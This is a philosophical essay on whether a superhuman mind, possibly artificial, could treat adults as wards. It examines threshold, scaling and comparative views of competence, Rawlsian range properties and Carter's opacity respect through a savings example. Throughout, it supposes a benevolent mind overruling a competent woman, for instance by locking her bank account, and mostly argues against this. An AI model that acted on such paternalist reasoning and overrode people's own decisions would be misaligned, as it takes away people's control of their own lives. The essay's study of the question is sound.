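# Competence thresholds for self-determination, and whether superhuman minds could treat adults as wards

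## The question and the terms it needs

Most societies let adults run their own lives, even badly. An adult may drink too much, marry the wrong person or refuse an operation that would save her life. But a parent or guardian may overrule children, and some adults with severe cognitive impairments, for their own good. The usual explanation is that most adults, unlike small children, can understand and weigh a decision well enough for it to count as their own to make.

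That explanation does not settle whether the right to decide for oneself is complete once a person has enough ability, or keeps growing with ability beyond that point. If it keeps growing, a mind far more capable than any human might be to adults roughly what adults are to children. "Superhuman mind" here means any mind, artificial or enhanced, that far exceeds the most capable humans in nearly all kinds of thinking.

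### The savings example

A healthy fifty-year-old woman of sound mind wants to put her life savings into a friend's restaurant. A benevolent superhuman mind, whose forecasts of this kind are very rarely wrong, predicts that the restaurant will fail and that she will regret the investment, and tells her so. She believes the forecast, thinks it over and decides to go ahead because she would rather try and fail than never try. May the superhuman mind stop her?

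The question assumes that the mind wants only her good and is right about her welfare. These are generous assumptions. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments against interference in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). The first is that people know their own circumstances better than outsiders do and care more about them, so outsiders will mostly interfere wrongly. This argument doesn't apply to a mind that knows her better than she knows herself and cares as much. The second is that coercing a grown person for her own good denies her standing as an independent agent, and that being able to choose is good even when the choice is unwise. Only this argument still counts against interfering with her. Whether a real superhuman mind would be kind is a serious but separate question. The issue here is whether kindness and knowledge together would entitle it to act as her guardian.

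The forecast of regret makes the mind's case look stronger than a bare claim to know best. Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of the restrictions, and a mind that can foresee regret seems sure to win that wager. Psychologists have found that most people predict their own future feelings very poorly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, so the mind could plausibly predict hers better than she does. But regretting a loss is different from wishing that someone had prevented it. At fifty-five she may regret the restaurant and still be glad that the decision was hers. The example is harder if the mind predicts that she will wish it had stepped in. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, would ask whether the standard she falls short of lies within her own evaluative outlook, which includes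 her "ideal" self, or wholly outside it. If the regret would come from values she already holds, the mind can say it is holding her to her own standard. Even then, Dworkin thinks a person is entitled to take some very great risks with her life, and he gives mountain-climbing as a case where a ban could interfere with someone's conception of who she is.

"Stop" also needs defining. In *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, Roberts (2017) distinguishes between checking whether a person is competent, blocking her temporarily, and blocking her permanently. In one of his cases, a patient who has long wanted her leg amputated asks a surgeon to do it. The surgeon may question her and postpone the operation in the meantime. Roberts holds that once she has shown she understands what she is asking for, others may no longer check, delay or forbid, because people care about when their plans go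 forward as well as whether they do. In the savings example, the checking is over and the mind is considering whether to lock the account.

### Autonomy rights, competence, paternalism and wards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own. *Autonomy rights*, by contrast, are rights to make decisions about one's own life without others overruling them for one's own good. A person could have a modest degree of the capacity but full rights, and a large part of the threshold view's task is to explain whether that combination makes sense.

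*Competence* is the ability to understand, weigh and make a decision well enough that it counts as one's own to make. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, lists its parts: telling the options apart, understanding their main consequences, taking rough account of probabilities, judging the consequences by one's own values, and making the decision that this judgement favours. Clinicians also look for *appreciation*, which means believing that the facts apply to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision-making capacity describes a confused elderly woman who can repeat what her surgeons have told her about her gangrenous feet, but talks about what she will do once they heal.

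People have all these abilities to different degrees, so competence is a scale. Doctors and courts, however, need a yes or a no, because somebody has to have the final say. "Competence" therefore refers to both a person's degree of ability and the verdict that she is competent. Den Hartogh points out that how much a person understands is a matter of fact, but deciding that it is enough requires a moral judgement. The verdict also applies to a particular kind of decision, so someone may be competent to choose her diet but not to manage her estate.

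*Paternalism* is interfering with someone's choice, or deciding in her place, for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry gives three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and whoever interferes does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. Paternalism is *soft* when her choice is uninformed or not voluntary, and *hard* when it is informed and voluntary. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Pulling him back is soft paternalism, but it would be hard paternalism if he knew it was unsafe and meant to cross anyway.

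Locking the woman's account would be hard paternalism, since she has heard the forecast and believes it. A defender of the mind might reply that nobody who really grasped such a forecast would go ahead, so her choice must be uninformed. That reply makes disagreement proof of ignorance, and it would turn every case of hard paternalism into a soft one. But some cases are borderline, such as den Hartogh's example of a woman with dementia whom others forbid to cook her own meals or spend her own money. The interference is soft, but she, unlike the man at the bridge, will not be grateful once someone has explained it to her. Den Hartogh concludes that the distinction between hard and soft paternalism carries less moral weight than people think. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, reports an opposing liberal argument that people have a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates whether or not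 the results are good.

A *ward* is a person whose decisions are made by a guardian charged with acting in her interest. A standing power to review the woman's decisions would make her a ward, but locking one account once would not. Guardianship can also be partial. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, an article that uses older terminology, questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing and defends laws that limit a guardian's powers. A superhuman mind might similarly claim control of the woman's finances but leave her medical care to her.

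### Three rules

Three rules could connect a person's competence to her right to decide. Let *c* be her competence in the decision at hand, and *R(c)* the strength of her autonomy rights.

The *threshold view* holds that anyone whose competence *c* reaches a sufficient level *t* has full rights of self-determination, and that competence above *t* adds no further rights. In the simplest version, anyone below *t* has none of these rights, though a defender of the view can allow partial rights there.

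On the *scaling view*, *R(c)* rises whenever *c* rises, and the rights are never complete. A large enough benefit to the person can outweigh them at any level of *c*.

On the *comparative view*, A may overrule B for B's good when the gap in their competence, *c*(A) − *c*(B), is greater than some margin *m*.

In an invented example where the rules give different results, a six-year-old has a competence of 20, the woman 100 and the superhuman mind 10,000, with *t* at 60 and *m* at 50.

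| Rule | The child (20) | The woman (100) | The superhuman mind (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Lacks full rights, so a guardian may decide | Full rights, against the mind as against anyone else | The same full rights as the woman, and no more |
| Scaling | Weak rights, which a modest benefit outweighs | Stronger rights, which a large benefit could still outweigh | Much stronger rights over its own life than she has over hers |
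| Comparative | Anyone above 70 may overrule | The mind may overrule her; a clever neighbour at 140 may not | No human may overrule it, but a mind abler by more than 50 may |

The scaling view threatens the woman less than it first appears to. Her rights depend on her own competence, so the arrival of a superhuman mind does not weaken them. But a mind that forecasts better can offer her larger and surer gains, so more of its interventions will outweigh her rights. The same would hold for a banker who happened to know what the mind knows. The difficulty with the view is that it gives quick-witted adults stronger rights over their own lives than slow ones, which few people would accept.

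Only the comparative view makes the woman a ward, and it also has trouble with ordinary human cases. Suppose adults range from 60 to 160. To protect every adult from every other, the margin must be at least 100. But then the woman, who is only 80 points ahead of a six-year-old, may not send her own child to bed. The rule matches ordinary practice only if adults differ from one another by less than the least able adult differs from a child, which is an empirical question. Den Hartogh considers a version with no margin, on which a person gains authority over a decision once others have more reason to trust her assessment of her interests than their own. He thinks this version goes too far because it would let people step in whenever they were sure that she was about to harm herself, and because it leaves out her self-respect, the trust between the parties and the value of governing oneself.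 A superhuman mind would meet the condition for stepping in nearly all the time, so this rule would amount to permanent guardianship.

On the threshold view, the woman is safe as long as the threshold stays where it is. Den Hartogh asks why it should be there. If all that matters is control over one's own life, then anybody who can tell options apart and choose between them should pass, and the threshold should be very low. If it is higher, he argues, something besides control must justify it, such as the person's welfare, and then it ought to rise when more is at stake. Roberts, among others, accepts a threshold that rises with risk. For a decision about one's life savings it might be 80, and the woman would still pass. If it were 110, she would fail, and the mind could lock her account while claiming that it never overrules a competent person. Den Hartogh objects to this because it presents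 a concern for her welfare as a finding about her abilities.

Bioethicists limit how high the threshold can be set by requiring that any acceptable account count most ordinary adults as competent most of the time, even when they make choices that harm themselves. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision-making capacity bases this limit entirely on practical needs in societies already committed to leaving most choices to individuals. The entry gives a superhuman mind no reason to share that commitment. Even a threshold that ignores risk could rise if ordinary life became harder to manage, a possibility the philosopher Daniel Wikler has stressed. Defenders of the threshold view must also explain how people with unequal abilities can have equal standing (the literature speaks of "range properties") and whether competence is really what separates adults from children.

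### Counting for more, overruling and ruling

Someone who says that a superhuman mind would be "above" us may be claiming any of three things. The first is that it has higher *moral status*, meaning that it counts for more for its own sake or is owed stronger protections. The second is *wardship*, meaning that it may overrule a person about her own life for her own good. The third is *authority*, meaning that it may make binding decisions for a community.

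Guardians today have authority over their wards without having a higher status. A daughter who manages the affairs of her father with dementia does not count for more than he does, and rescuers in a fire would owe them both the same. A being can also have a higher status without having a guardian's authority. Many people believe that a human being counts for more than a wild deer, but hardly any of them infer that humans may manage the deer's life for its own good. If the superhuman mind had a higher status than the woman, it might have first claim on the last place in a lifeboat, but she would still have the right to risk her own savings.

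Authority is distinct from both. Den Hartogh explains it with the rule of the road. When a government rules that people drive on the left, they have a reason to do so because the government decided it, and they would have had the same kind of reason to drive on the right if it had chosen that. Legislators can have this power over drivers without counting for more than drivers do, and without any power to decide how a driver invests her money. The daughter, by contrast, decides for her father but cannot make a traffic law.

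Everyday language blurs these claims. In *Future Incompetence*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) asks people who think their superior minds justify ruling the lives of others whether they would accept such rule from future people with greatly enhanced minds. His question concerns wardship, although the word "rule" suggests government. A mind might be an excellent judge of tax policy and still have no right to control the woman's bank account, or the other way round. An argument from superior ability therefore needs a separate premise for each of these powers, since a premise that supports one may not support the others.

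### What could settle it

Philosophical argument bears on the question most directly, since it can be used to test whether a step, a slope or a gap has a rationale and what each would commit people to elsewhere. Legislators and judges have had to choose workable rules, so the law shows which rule societies live by, though that rule may be mistaken. Tests of competence provide evidence about the factual assumptions, such as how widely adults differ and whether assessors can find a threshold at all. History shows what happened when some adults claimed to know better and made others their wards. Those guardians were often neither benevolent nor right, so the record is a poor test of the savings example as stipulated, but a much better guide to how far anyone should trust a guardian who claims to meet the stipulations.

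## Range properties: how unequal abilities could ground equal standing

On the threshold view, a woman with a competence of 100 and a neighbour with 140 have the same rights over their own lives. This is odd, because competence matters a great deal up to the threshold and then stops mattering. Philosophers have mostly argued about this oddity in connection with a related belief, that all persons have equal moral status, but much of what they found also applies to autonomy rights.

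In *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962, Bernard Williams (2005) describes a dilemma. The claim that people are equal is plainly false if it means that they are equal in skill, intelligence, strength or virtue. Taken to mean only that they are all human, it is true but seems too thin to support any political demand. The abilities that help people to live virtuously, such as intelligence, sympathy and resolve, also vary from person to person, which is a problem for a defender of equality who looks for some special moral capacity that everyone has to the same degree.

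Immanuel Kant avoided the problem of unequal abilities by basing equality on a capacity outside the observable world. On his view, each person has a free rational will, sometimes called the noumenal self, which is not a natural ability, so nobody can have more of it than anyone else. Williams compares this to the Christian idea that everyone is equally a child of God. He objects that people use evidence to decide whether someone was responsible for an action, and the evidence shows different degrees of rational control. If people are not equally responsible for what they do, he argues, not much remains of their equality as moral agents.

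Williams himself suggests that we owe everyone an effort to see the world from their point of view. An engineer may write off a man who spent his life on a machine that could never work, but from a human point of view the man is someone who wanted to be a successful inventor. This effort would do little to protect the woman with the restaurant, because a superhuman mind could understand exactly why she wants to invest, better than her friends do, and still lock her account. Christiano makes a related objection in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*. He argues that seeing things from someone's point of view also helps a person to manipulate her, so there must be some further reason to take her concerns seriously.

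### Rawls's range property

In section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls tried to avoid both halves of the dilemma. He based equality on natural abilities, which vary, but only on whether a person's abilities fall within a certain range. His example is the points inside a circle. They have different positions, but a point near the centre is no more inside the circle than a point near the edge.

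The general definition is simple. Let *S(x)* be the degree to which *x* has some property that comes in degrees, and let *N* be a range of values on that scale. The range property *R* is then:

*R(x)* = 1 if *S(x)* lies in *N*, and *R(x)* = 0 if it does not.

Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, illustrates range properties with length. Things vary in length, but each either is or is not more than ten metres long. He distinguishes range properties from what he calls *bare* properties, such as having a length, which require only having something to some degree, with no cut-off.

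The table applies these ideas to the invented competence scores, with one row for status that simply follows ability.

| Basis of standing | Child (20) | Woman (100) | Neighbour (140) | Superhuman mind (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to ability (woman = 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 100 |
| Range property: 60 and above | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Range property: 60 to 160 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare property: any competence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

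Rawls's range has a minimum and no maximum, like the second row. The property he chose is being a *moral person*, which Andersson, in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, breaks down into two capacities. One is the capacity for a conception of the good, which means forming a view about what is worth pursuing in life and pursuing it rationally. The other is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding principles of justice, acting on them and normally wanting to. Rawls didn't say exactly how much of each a person needs, only that the overwhelming majority of people have enough. He also included those, such as children, who have the potential for these capacities but haven't developed them yet.

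### Why the line falls where it does

Any scale can be used to define any number of range properties. Being taller than 150 centimetres is one, and nobody thinks it makes people equals in any way that matters. So Rawls needs a reason for choosing his range. As Kirby puts the objection, for any range a philosopher proposes, a critic can propose another that starts slightly higher or lower and ask why the difference matters. The answer has practical importance for the woman, because if there is no reason for putting the line at 60, there is also none against putting it at 5,000.

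Some of this worry is only about vagueness. Nobody can name the day a child acquires a sense of justice, but that doesn't show that the difference between a toddler and an adult is arbitrary. The harder complaint is that Rawls gives no independent reason for caring about the difference. He wrote that the conception of justice settles which range property is the right one. D. A. Lloyd Thomas, an early critic, took this to refer to the original position, Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own abilities. People in that position would want principles that ignore differences in ability, since they might turn out to be among the less able. But Rawls gives each of them an equal say because he already regards them as equals, so on this reading the argument would assume the equality it was supposed to prove.

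Andersson agrees that this argument would be circular, but he finds a better one in Rawls's remark that people who can give justice are owed it. Rawls's principles divide the benefits and burdens of productive cooperation among the people who take part. To take part, a person must be able to understand common rules and keep to them, and that ability is the sense of justice. The threshold is therefore the point at which someone becomes able to take part. This argument isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on the participants already being equals.

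It also seems to leave people out. Suppose someone is born with a severe cognitive impairment that leaves her much worse off than everyone else. Luck egalitarians, who think it unjust for anyone to be worse off through bad luck, would say she has a claim of justice, even if she could never follow a system of rules. Christie Hartley argues that people with such impairments do cooperate, by responding to others and contributing to family life. Andersson accepts that both points may be right, but thinks they belong to other parts of justice, such as humanitarian aid or compensation, which have their own principles.

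These replies make the line easier to defend by applying it to fewer questions. Andersson thinks a similar argument for the whole of morality, or even all of justice, would be highly implausible. His defence is about how to divide the product of cooperation, so it doesn't settle whether a guardian may lock a woman's bank account. But it does give an example of a good reason for drawing a line. The ability matters because it makes something else possible, and that becomes possible at a certain level of ability.

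Jeremy Waldron, in *One Another's Equals* (2017), asks for a reason of this kind, one that explains why the range matters and not just the underlying scale. Kirby reports two of his examples, in which the cut-off is not chosen at random. In Thomas Hobbes's theory, people differ in bodily strength, but what counts is whether another person is a mortal threat that one cannot safely dismiss. Nearly everybody is, because even a weak man can kill a strong one. In John Locke's theory, people differ in how well they reason, but what counts is whether they can come to know God through abstract thought.

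Christiano offers a secular candidate, the capacity for reflection. He says a real threshold should have a large jump in capacity at the line and only negligible differences above it. Adult humans can evaluate the norms by which they form beliefs and act, and can change them. Other higher mammals, as far as we can tell, can't. He thinks this jump gives a good reason for treating persons differently from other animals, but he admits that reflection meets only the first condition, because some people reflect a good deal better than others.

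### Why more ability should not count for more

That admission leads to the second objection, which most critics of Rawls consider the more serious. Christiano reasons that a certain capacity gives persons a special status because it is valuable. Some persons have more of this capacity, and more of it is more valuable, so they should have a higher status. Richard Arneson calls this a "pressure of reason" against equality. Peter Singer asks in *Practical Ethics* why a finer sense of justice should not bring a higher grade of moral status. Andersson's list of philosophers who make some version of this objection also includes Geoffrey Cupit, George Sher, Jeff McMahan and Shelly Kagan.

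Justifying the threshold doesn't answer the objection because, as Floris (2023) points out in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, the threshold settles who has the status, but not whether they all have it equally. Kirby adds that appealing to a bare property instead only moves the problem. If what matters is having any capacity for reflection at all, one can still ask why a greater capacity doesn't matter more.

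The claim that human differences are tiny is the wrong defense of equal standing for anyone who worries about superhuman minds. The gap between Einstein and an average person may well be trivial beside the gap between an average person and a chimpanzee. But this defense makes equality depend on nobody being very far above the rest, and a superhuman mind would be.

Andersson instead argues that a sense of justice confers standing because it lets a person take part in cooperation, not because it is valuable. People who are better at cooperating don't take part any more than others do. Similarly, anyone who can follow the rules of chess can play, and a grandmaster starts with the same sixteen pieces as a beginner. But players could also agree to a handicap, and Andersson concedes that his account of the line is compatible with giving abler people more weight when society chooses its principles.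 He therefore needs a second argument for equality.

Andersson takes an argument from Rawls. Nobody deserves the genes or the upbringing that made them clever, and Rawls argued that such undeserved advantages should not determine people's shares of wealth. Andersson thinks it is just as implausible that they should determine how much respect and consideration a person is worth. He calls this a prima facie argument and accepts that a good explanation of why better participants deserve more could defeat it.

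Floris thinks the appeal to luck proves too much. Being above the line at all is also a matter of luck. If luck disqualifies the difference between 100 and 140, it should disqualify the difference between 20 and 100 as well. He considers two ways out:

- **Degrees of luck.** Someone might say that being a moral person is less a matter of chance than having some exact level of ability. But then both kinds of luck should count, with different weights, and that gives near-equality at best. The degree of chance also varies between people. Of two infants who both grow up to be moral persons, one who began with a severe cognitive disability was much less likely to get there, and it would be strange if her status were less secure for that reason.
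- **Identity.** Christiano suggests that crossing the line turns a being into something new, while a change above the line leaves it the same being. Floris imagines Sara, who has highly developed moral and intellectual capacities, and then a version of her with barely enough to pass. He doubts that this second person would still be Sara.

Andersson answers the same worry differently. The luck of being able to follow rules matters because a person who can't follow them can't join a scheme that consists of rules. This reason doesn't support ranking the people who have joined. The answer seems to me more than a verbal trick, but it works only if we already have a reason for the threshold that doesn't appeal to the value of the capacity.

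Floris concludes that the reason for ignoring differences in ability must come from the attitude we owe to persons. This attitude would have to be a fitting response to whatever gives persons their status, as praise is a fitting response to a commendable act. It would also have to be basic enough to outweigh competing duties, without already assuming that persons are equals. The best-known candidate is Ian Carter's opacity respect, which means not grading the abilities that underlie a person's standing as an agent. Floris doubts that this is the right attitude, so he gives the conditions for a solution but not the solution itself.

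Christiano thinks an egalitarian who accepts that people differ in rational capacity has two options. In the first, greater rational capacity brings somewhat higher status. Society would still try to cancel out how differences in strength, beauty and, in many circumstances, IQ affect people's well-being. But it would let those with greater moral, aesthetic or intellectual capacities live better lives by using them, because such lives would be a fitting response to those capacities. He considers this a modest departure from equality.

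On the other route, differences above the line are like differences in talent, which nobody deserves and which don't affect status. Christiano imagines two people who love the same Beethoven quartet and have had the same education, though one hears much more in it than the other. If a drug could improve the weaker listener's capacity, we would seem to have a reason to give it to him, and withholding it might be unfair. That makes little sense if the capacity fixes his status, because we respond to a person's status and have no duty to raise it. Christiano leans towards this route but doesn't think he has fully explained it. It seems to imply, for instance, that if we could move some capacity from the better listener to the weaker one, we would have a reason to do so.

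Neither route would make the woman a ward. On the first, a superhuman mind might have a claim to a better life than hers, but that claim wouldn't give it power over her bank account. On the second, its abilities don't give it a higher status, and they might even be a reason to enhance her abilities.

Kirby tries to derive equality from the differences themselves, developing an idea of Herbert Spiegelberg's. Let *r* be the most good a person can do, *e* the good she actually does, and *m* = *e*/*r* the moral value of her effort. If the woman can do 100 units of good and does 80, and the superhuman mind can do 10,000 and does 8,000, both score 0.8. Each can reach any score between 0 and 1, so they have equal potential despite the gap in ability. This avoids the pressure of reason, but it isn't obvious what follows from it. Kirby tentatively suggests that people with equal potential should,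 as far as possible, have equal power to do good. That is an argument about opportunities, and it has little bearing on who may overrule whom.

None of these replies refutes the objection outright, but the objection doesn't prove inequality either. Kirby describes it as a presumption that a good enough explanation could defeat. The more promising explanations treat the capacity as a condition for some activity, rather than as a valuable possession that some people have more of. For autonomy rights, that activity would presumably be running one's own life.

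### A superhuman mind inside the range

If a range has a floor and no ceiling, a superhuman mind that passes the floor is within the range, as we are. Intelligence alone wouldn't qualify it on Rawls's account, which also requires a sense of justice, but a benevolent mind like the one in the savings example could plausibly have that too. It would then have the same standing as the woman, and its other 9,900 points wouldn't raise that standing, just as the neighbour's extra 40 don't raise the neighbour's.

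Waldron allows that a range may have an upper limit, but an upper limit needs a reason as much as a lower one does. A range from 60 to 160 would cover the human adults in the example and exclude the mind, but the fact that humans stop at 160 isn't a reason to end the range there. Christiano notes the traditional belief that God and the angels rank above human beings, which would suggest a second threshold higher up. Anyone arguing for that threshold would have to identify what changes there.

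A more immediate difficulty is that some reasons for the range might not hold between humans and superhuman minds. Hobbes's reason is the clearest case, because the woman is a mortal threat to her neighbour but perhaps not to a superhuman mind. If equality rests on mutual danger, she would then not be that mind's equal, although nothing about her has changed. Andersson's reason is safer but still depends on circumstances. The woman can understand and keep to fair terms, but she may share no productive scheme with a mind that needs nothing from human labour, and terms too complicated for any human to follow would shut her out of one. Christiano's reason holds up best, because the ability to reflect on and revise one's values doesn't depend on who else is around.

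Even if the woman's place in the range were secure, that would not settle the savings example. Rawls counted children as equals because of their potential, but he did not conclude that parents may never overrule them. Christiano similarly holds that we must promote every person's well-being, which may mean promoting it directly for children, and can mean giving others the conditions to achieve it themselves. He also defends a right not to be used merely for other people's purposes, but a benevolent mind that locks the woman's account stops her from living by her own purposes without using her for anyone's.

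The comparative view is compatible with equal status. Its rule applies to everyone in the range on the same terms, including the superhuman mind. Nobody counts for less, but the woman still loses control of her savings. To protect her, a defender of the threshold view has to show that being able to run one's own life well enough gives a person a complete right to run it, even against someone who could run it better.

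## Whether respect requires ignoring differences above the threshold

The idea of opacity respect comes from Ian Carter, a political philosopher at the University of Pavia. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), Carter asks in what sense persons are equal. He answers that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", paying attention only to their outward features as agents.

### The argument, premise by premise

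1. Persons have certain *agential capacities*, the abilities that make someone an agent, to at least a minimum degree.
2. To respect a person's dignity as an agent, others must take those capacities as given and not look behind her conduct to grade them.
3. Differences in the capacities above the minimum are therefore not reasons for treating one person differently from another.
4. Someone who respects persons can respond only to the fact that each of them has enough, and in that respect they are equal.

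The capacities in the first premise include rational thought, evaluative judgement and an understanding of one's place in the world, according to a passage from Carter quoted in Bennett (2018), *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*. Carter follows Rawls in relying on a range property, so it matters only whether a person has enough of these capacities.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Suppose the woman with the restaurant plan goes to her bank to transfer the money, and the clerk asks her to solve some logic puzzles first so he can see how good her judgement is. He is polite, the test is accurate and she would pass easily. Most people would still feel insulted, and a high score wouldn't make up for it. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter (2021) explains that there is something disrespectful about assessing, as the clerk does, the very capacities that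 someone's standing as a moral person depends on.

She would have no such complaint against a doctor who tested her memory after a stroke, or an examiner who failed her on a driving test. She went to them to find out how well she was doing, and they use the results only for that purpose.

Opacity respect is also compatible with having a low opinion of someone. Philosophers distinguish *appraisal respect*, which means esteem, from *recognition respect*, which means acknowledging a person's standing and the rights that go with it. Carter's argument concerns recognition respect, which a man can have for his sister even if he thinks she is bad at business.

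The third step can be put in symbols, though they are not Carter's. Let *T(c, e)* be how someone treats a person with competence *c* in outward circumstances *e*, such as what she has signed or said. Opacity then requires that

*T(c, e)* = *T(c′, e)* whenever *c* and *c′* are both at least *t*.

This rules out the comparative view, on which one mind may overrule another once the gap in their competence is wide enough. If the required gap were 50 points, a superhuman mind at 10,000 could overrule both the woman at 100 and her neighbour at 140, but not an enhanced human at 9,960. Only their scores would justify treating them differently.

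Equal status alone does not rule out the comparative view, because a threshold can settle who has basic rights without settling how others should treat them. As Bennett explains, Carter adds that everyone above the threshold may also demand to be treated without regard to how far above it they are.

### Which relationships call for opacity

Carter thinks opacity is right only in some relationships. In the interview he says it seems appropriate where we think people should be treated as equals, and his main example is the relation between a state and its citizens. A government that gave extra votes to quick reasoners would be doing on a large scale what the bank clerk did.

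Individuals are a harder case, because friends and employers assess people all the time. In *Basic Equality and the Site of Egalitarian Justice*, Carter (2013) suggests that there are two kinds of basic equality. One matters in respectful relations between individuals and gives them duties to each other, while the other matters between the state and its citizens.

Christopher Nathan raised two objections to Carter's view of the state's role. If only the state owes opacity, private individuals remain free to pursue any kind of equality, including equality of ability. But if individuals who promote equality are acting on the state's behalf, opacity would forbid many of the normal assessments people make of each other. Carter answers in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019) by separating two versions of his account. On the "state only" version, individuals owe one another no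 opacity. On the "twofold" version, both individuals and the state owe opacity about basic agential capacities, and the state also owes it about certain non-basic ones. An employer could then presumably test an applicant's bookkeeping, but not grade her general fitness to make decisions.

Some egalitarians want the state to compensate people whose internal resources, such as their powers of reasoning, are weaker than other people's. The state can't do this without measuring those resources, so Carter concludes that opacity rules it out wherever the resources are among the capacities that make someone a moral person. Opacity still allows policies that equalise external resources or freedom. Gabriel Wollner takes this result as a reason to reject opacity and bases equality on being human instead. Carter replies that Wollner's basis either favours our species arbitrarily or includes too much,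 and that he has yet to see a convincing alternative to his own. That is a fair reply to Wollner, but many people who find planning and reasoning hard would accept having their abilities measured if it meant they got help.

### The 2021 restatement

Some critics find it odd to base equality on a property that seems to hide real differences. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, responds that range properties are common, "higher level" features of social reality that depend on the levels below them. For example, one driver may pass the driving test without a fault and another may barely pass, but both hold a full licence. A police officer can ask only whether they have one without pretending that they drive equally well.

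Carter argues that people construct one another's moral or political status, and that they ought to base it on the range property and not directly on the underlying scale. He also insists that only an empirical property can support a claim of equal status, which seems to exclude Kant's appeal to a self outside the observable world.

The restatement shows that someone can ignore differences without denying them, but they still need a reason to ignore them. Licences have a cut-off because roads are safe enough when drivers reach a certain standard, whereas Carter's reason for the cut-off in status is still respect. And if people construct status, a society that included superhuman minds could construct it differently, with a grade of "fully competent" that no human reached. Carter's claim about how status is constructed wouldn't rule this out, so the woman would have to rely on his claim about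 how it *ought* to be constructed.

### Does someone have to look inside first?

We owe opacity only to people above the minimum, so somebody apparently has to find out who they are, and that seems to require the inspection that opacity forbids.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because it is possible to check whether someone meets a threshold and then ignore how far above it they are. A doorman who checks that his customers are over 18 has no reason afterwards to treat a 60-year-old better than a 30-year-old. Most adults never face even this kind of check on their competence because, as Carter describes it, we ascribe the range property to them without further investigation.

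But the presumption would be worthless if a superhuman mind could investigate whenever a choice looked foolish to it, because it could then reopen the question every week. Roberts's rule about the surgeon, that the questions must stop once the patient has shown she understands, would give the woman the protection she needs. Carter's account needs a similar rule, and opacity doesn't supply one, since it applies only after someone has passed the threshold.

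Carter is more concerned about the kind of circularity that Lloyd Thomas saw in Rawls, so he says the reason for choosing the range property must be independent of equality, and he offers respect as that reason.

Opacity also doesn't settle where the minimum lies, and Bennett notes that this takes a further theory. If the minimum were 5,000, superhuman minds would owe opacity to each other but could examine the woman as freely as a paediatrician examines a six-year-old. Opacity is therefore a reason to ignore points above the minimum, but it doesn't rule out moving the minimum itself.

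### Does respect explain equality or restate it?

A sceptic might say that Carter's explanation is circular, because he says we should ignore the differences out of respect, and that respect requires this because grading people is disrespectful. His explanation works only if the treatment at the bank is insulting whether or not we already believe in equality.

I doubt that the bank example can show this. In a society where everyone accepts that the old outrank the young, a young man might feel no insult when an elder tests his judgement before releasing his money. If so, our indignation may come from believing that the clerk is no better than his customer, and respect would rest on equality instead of the other way round. Carter could answer that the young man ought to mind, but he would need an argument for that besides our indignation.

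Carter's description of the link between status and the range property raises a related problem. He says that status *supervenes* on the property, which means that status cannot differ unless the property does. Kirby thinks philosophers should state the problem in terms of *grounding*, which means that one thing holds because of another. Status could match the range property perfectly without holding because of it, so the appeal to respect has to explain why the property gives rise to status.

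Bennett assumes that relating to each other as equals is valuable, and uses opacity to explain what it involves. On his account, we treat what a person thinks and does as the product of at least a threshold level of thought. We owe her a hearing and some initial credibility, and we may criticise her when she does worse than someone with that level of ability reasonably could. He connects this with P. F. Strawson's contrast between engaging with someone as a participant in a relationship and managing her as a causal system, adjusting the inputs to get better outputs. This account is much more specific than "treat people as equals", but it gives a being that sees no value in relating to us that way no reason to do so.

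Dean (2021), in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, raises doubts about building on the first premise. "Capacity" can mean a potential that someone may never realise, or an ability they have developed. If it means potential, every person may well have it, but the usual response to potential is to encourage it. A professor who sees that a student could be a brilliant physicist feels she should help him become one, but she doesn't acquire a whole system of duties towards him as a result. If "capacity" means a well-developed ability, some adults don't have it. Dean describes a person whose incoherent aims and choices make her and the people around her miserable.

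Carter's minimum presumably requires some actual ability, but not much, so Dean's challenge is to explain why a barely realised ability should entitle someone to full respect. Dean believes in a duty to respect all, or nearly all, persons, but thinks it may rest on something else, such as the good results of universal respect or the terms that idealised bargainers would agree on. These foundations raise new questions for humans alongside superhuman minds, because including such minds might change the results and the terms.

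### A mind that cannot help seeing

Carter and Bennett write about human beings and their institutions, so applying their ideas to a superhuman mind is an inference. The obvious obstacle is that such a mind might learn exactly how well the woman reasons from five minutes of conversation, whereas the bank clerk can put his puzzles away. If respect required not knowing how well people reason, the mind could never respect anybody.

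Carter allows that we may perceive people's varying capacities, but in another passage that Bennett quotes, he says we refuse to let those perceptions count among our reasons for treating people as we do. Bennett compares this to what Joseph Raz called *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons to disregard other reasons. If a father with authority over his daughter tells her to do the dishes, she is supposed to do them without weighing his instruction against the other things she might do with that time. Bennett also compares opacity to tact, which a person needs precisely when she knows something or could easily find it out.

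So the mind may know that the woman's judgement scores 100 and its own 10,000, as long as it doesn't lock her account for that reason. It can forecast that the restaurant will close without grading her, but the forecast can't be its only reason for overruling her, because she accepts it and still wants to try. The mind also has to think either that she weighs the risk badly or that her weighing of it doesn't count. If it thinks she weighs the risk badly, it is grading her evaluative judgement, one of the capacities on Carter's list, and under opacity it may not act on that grade.

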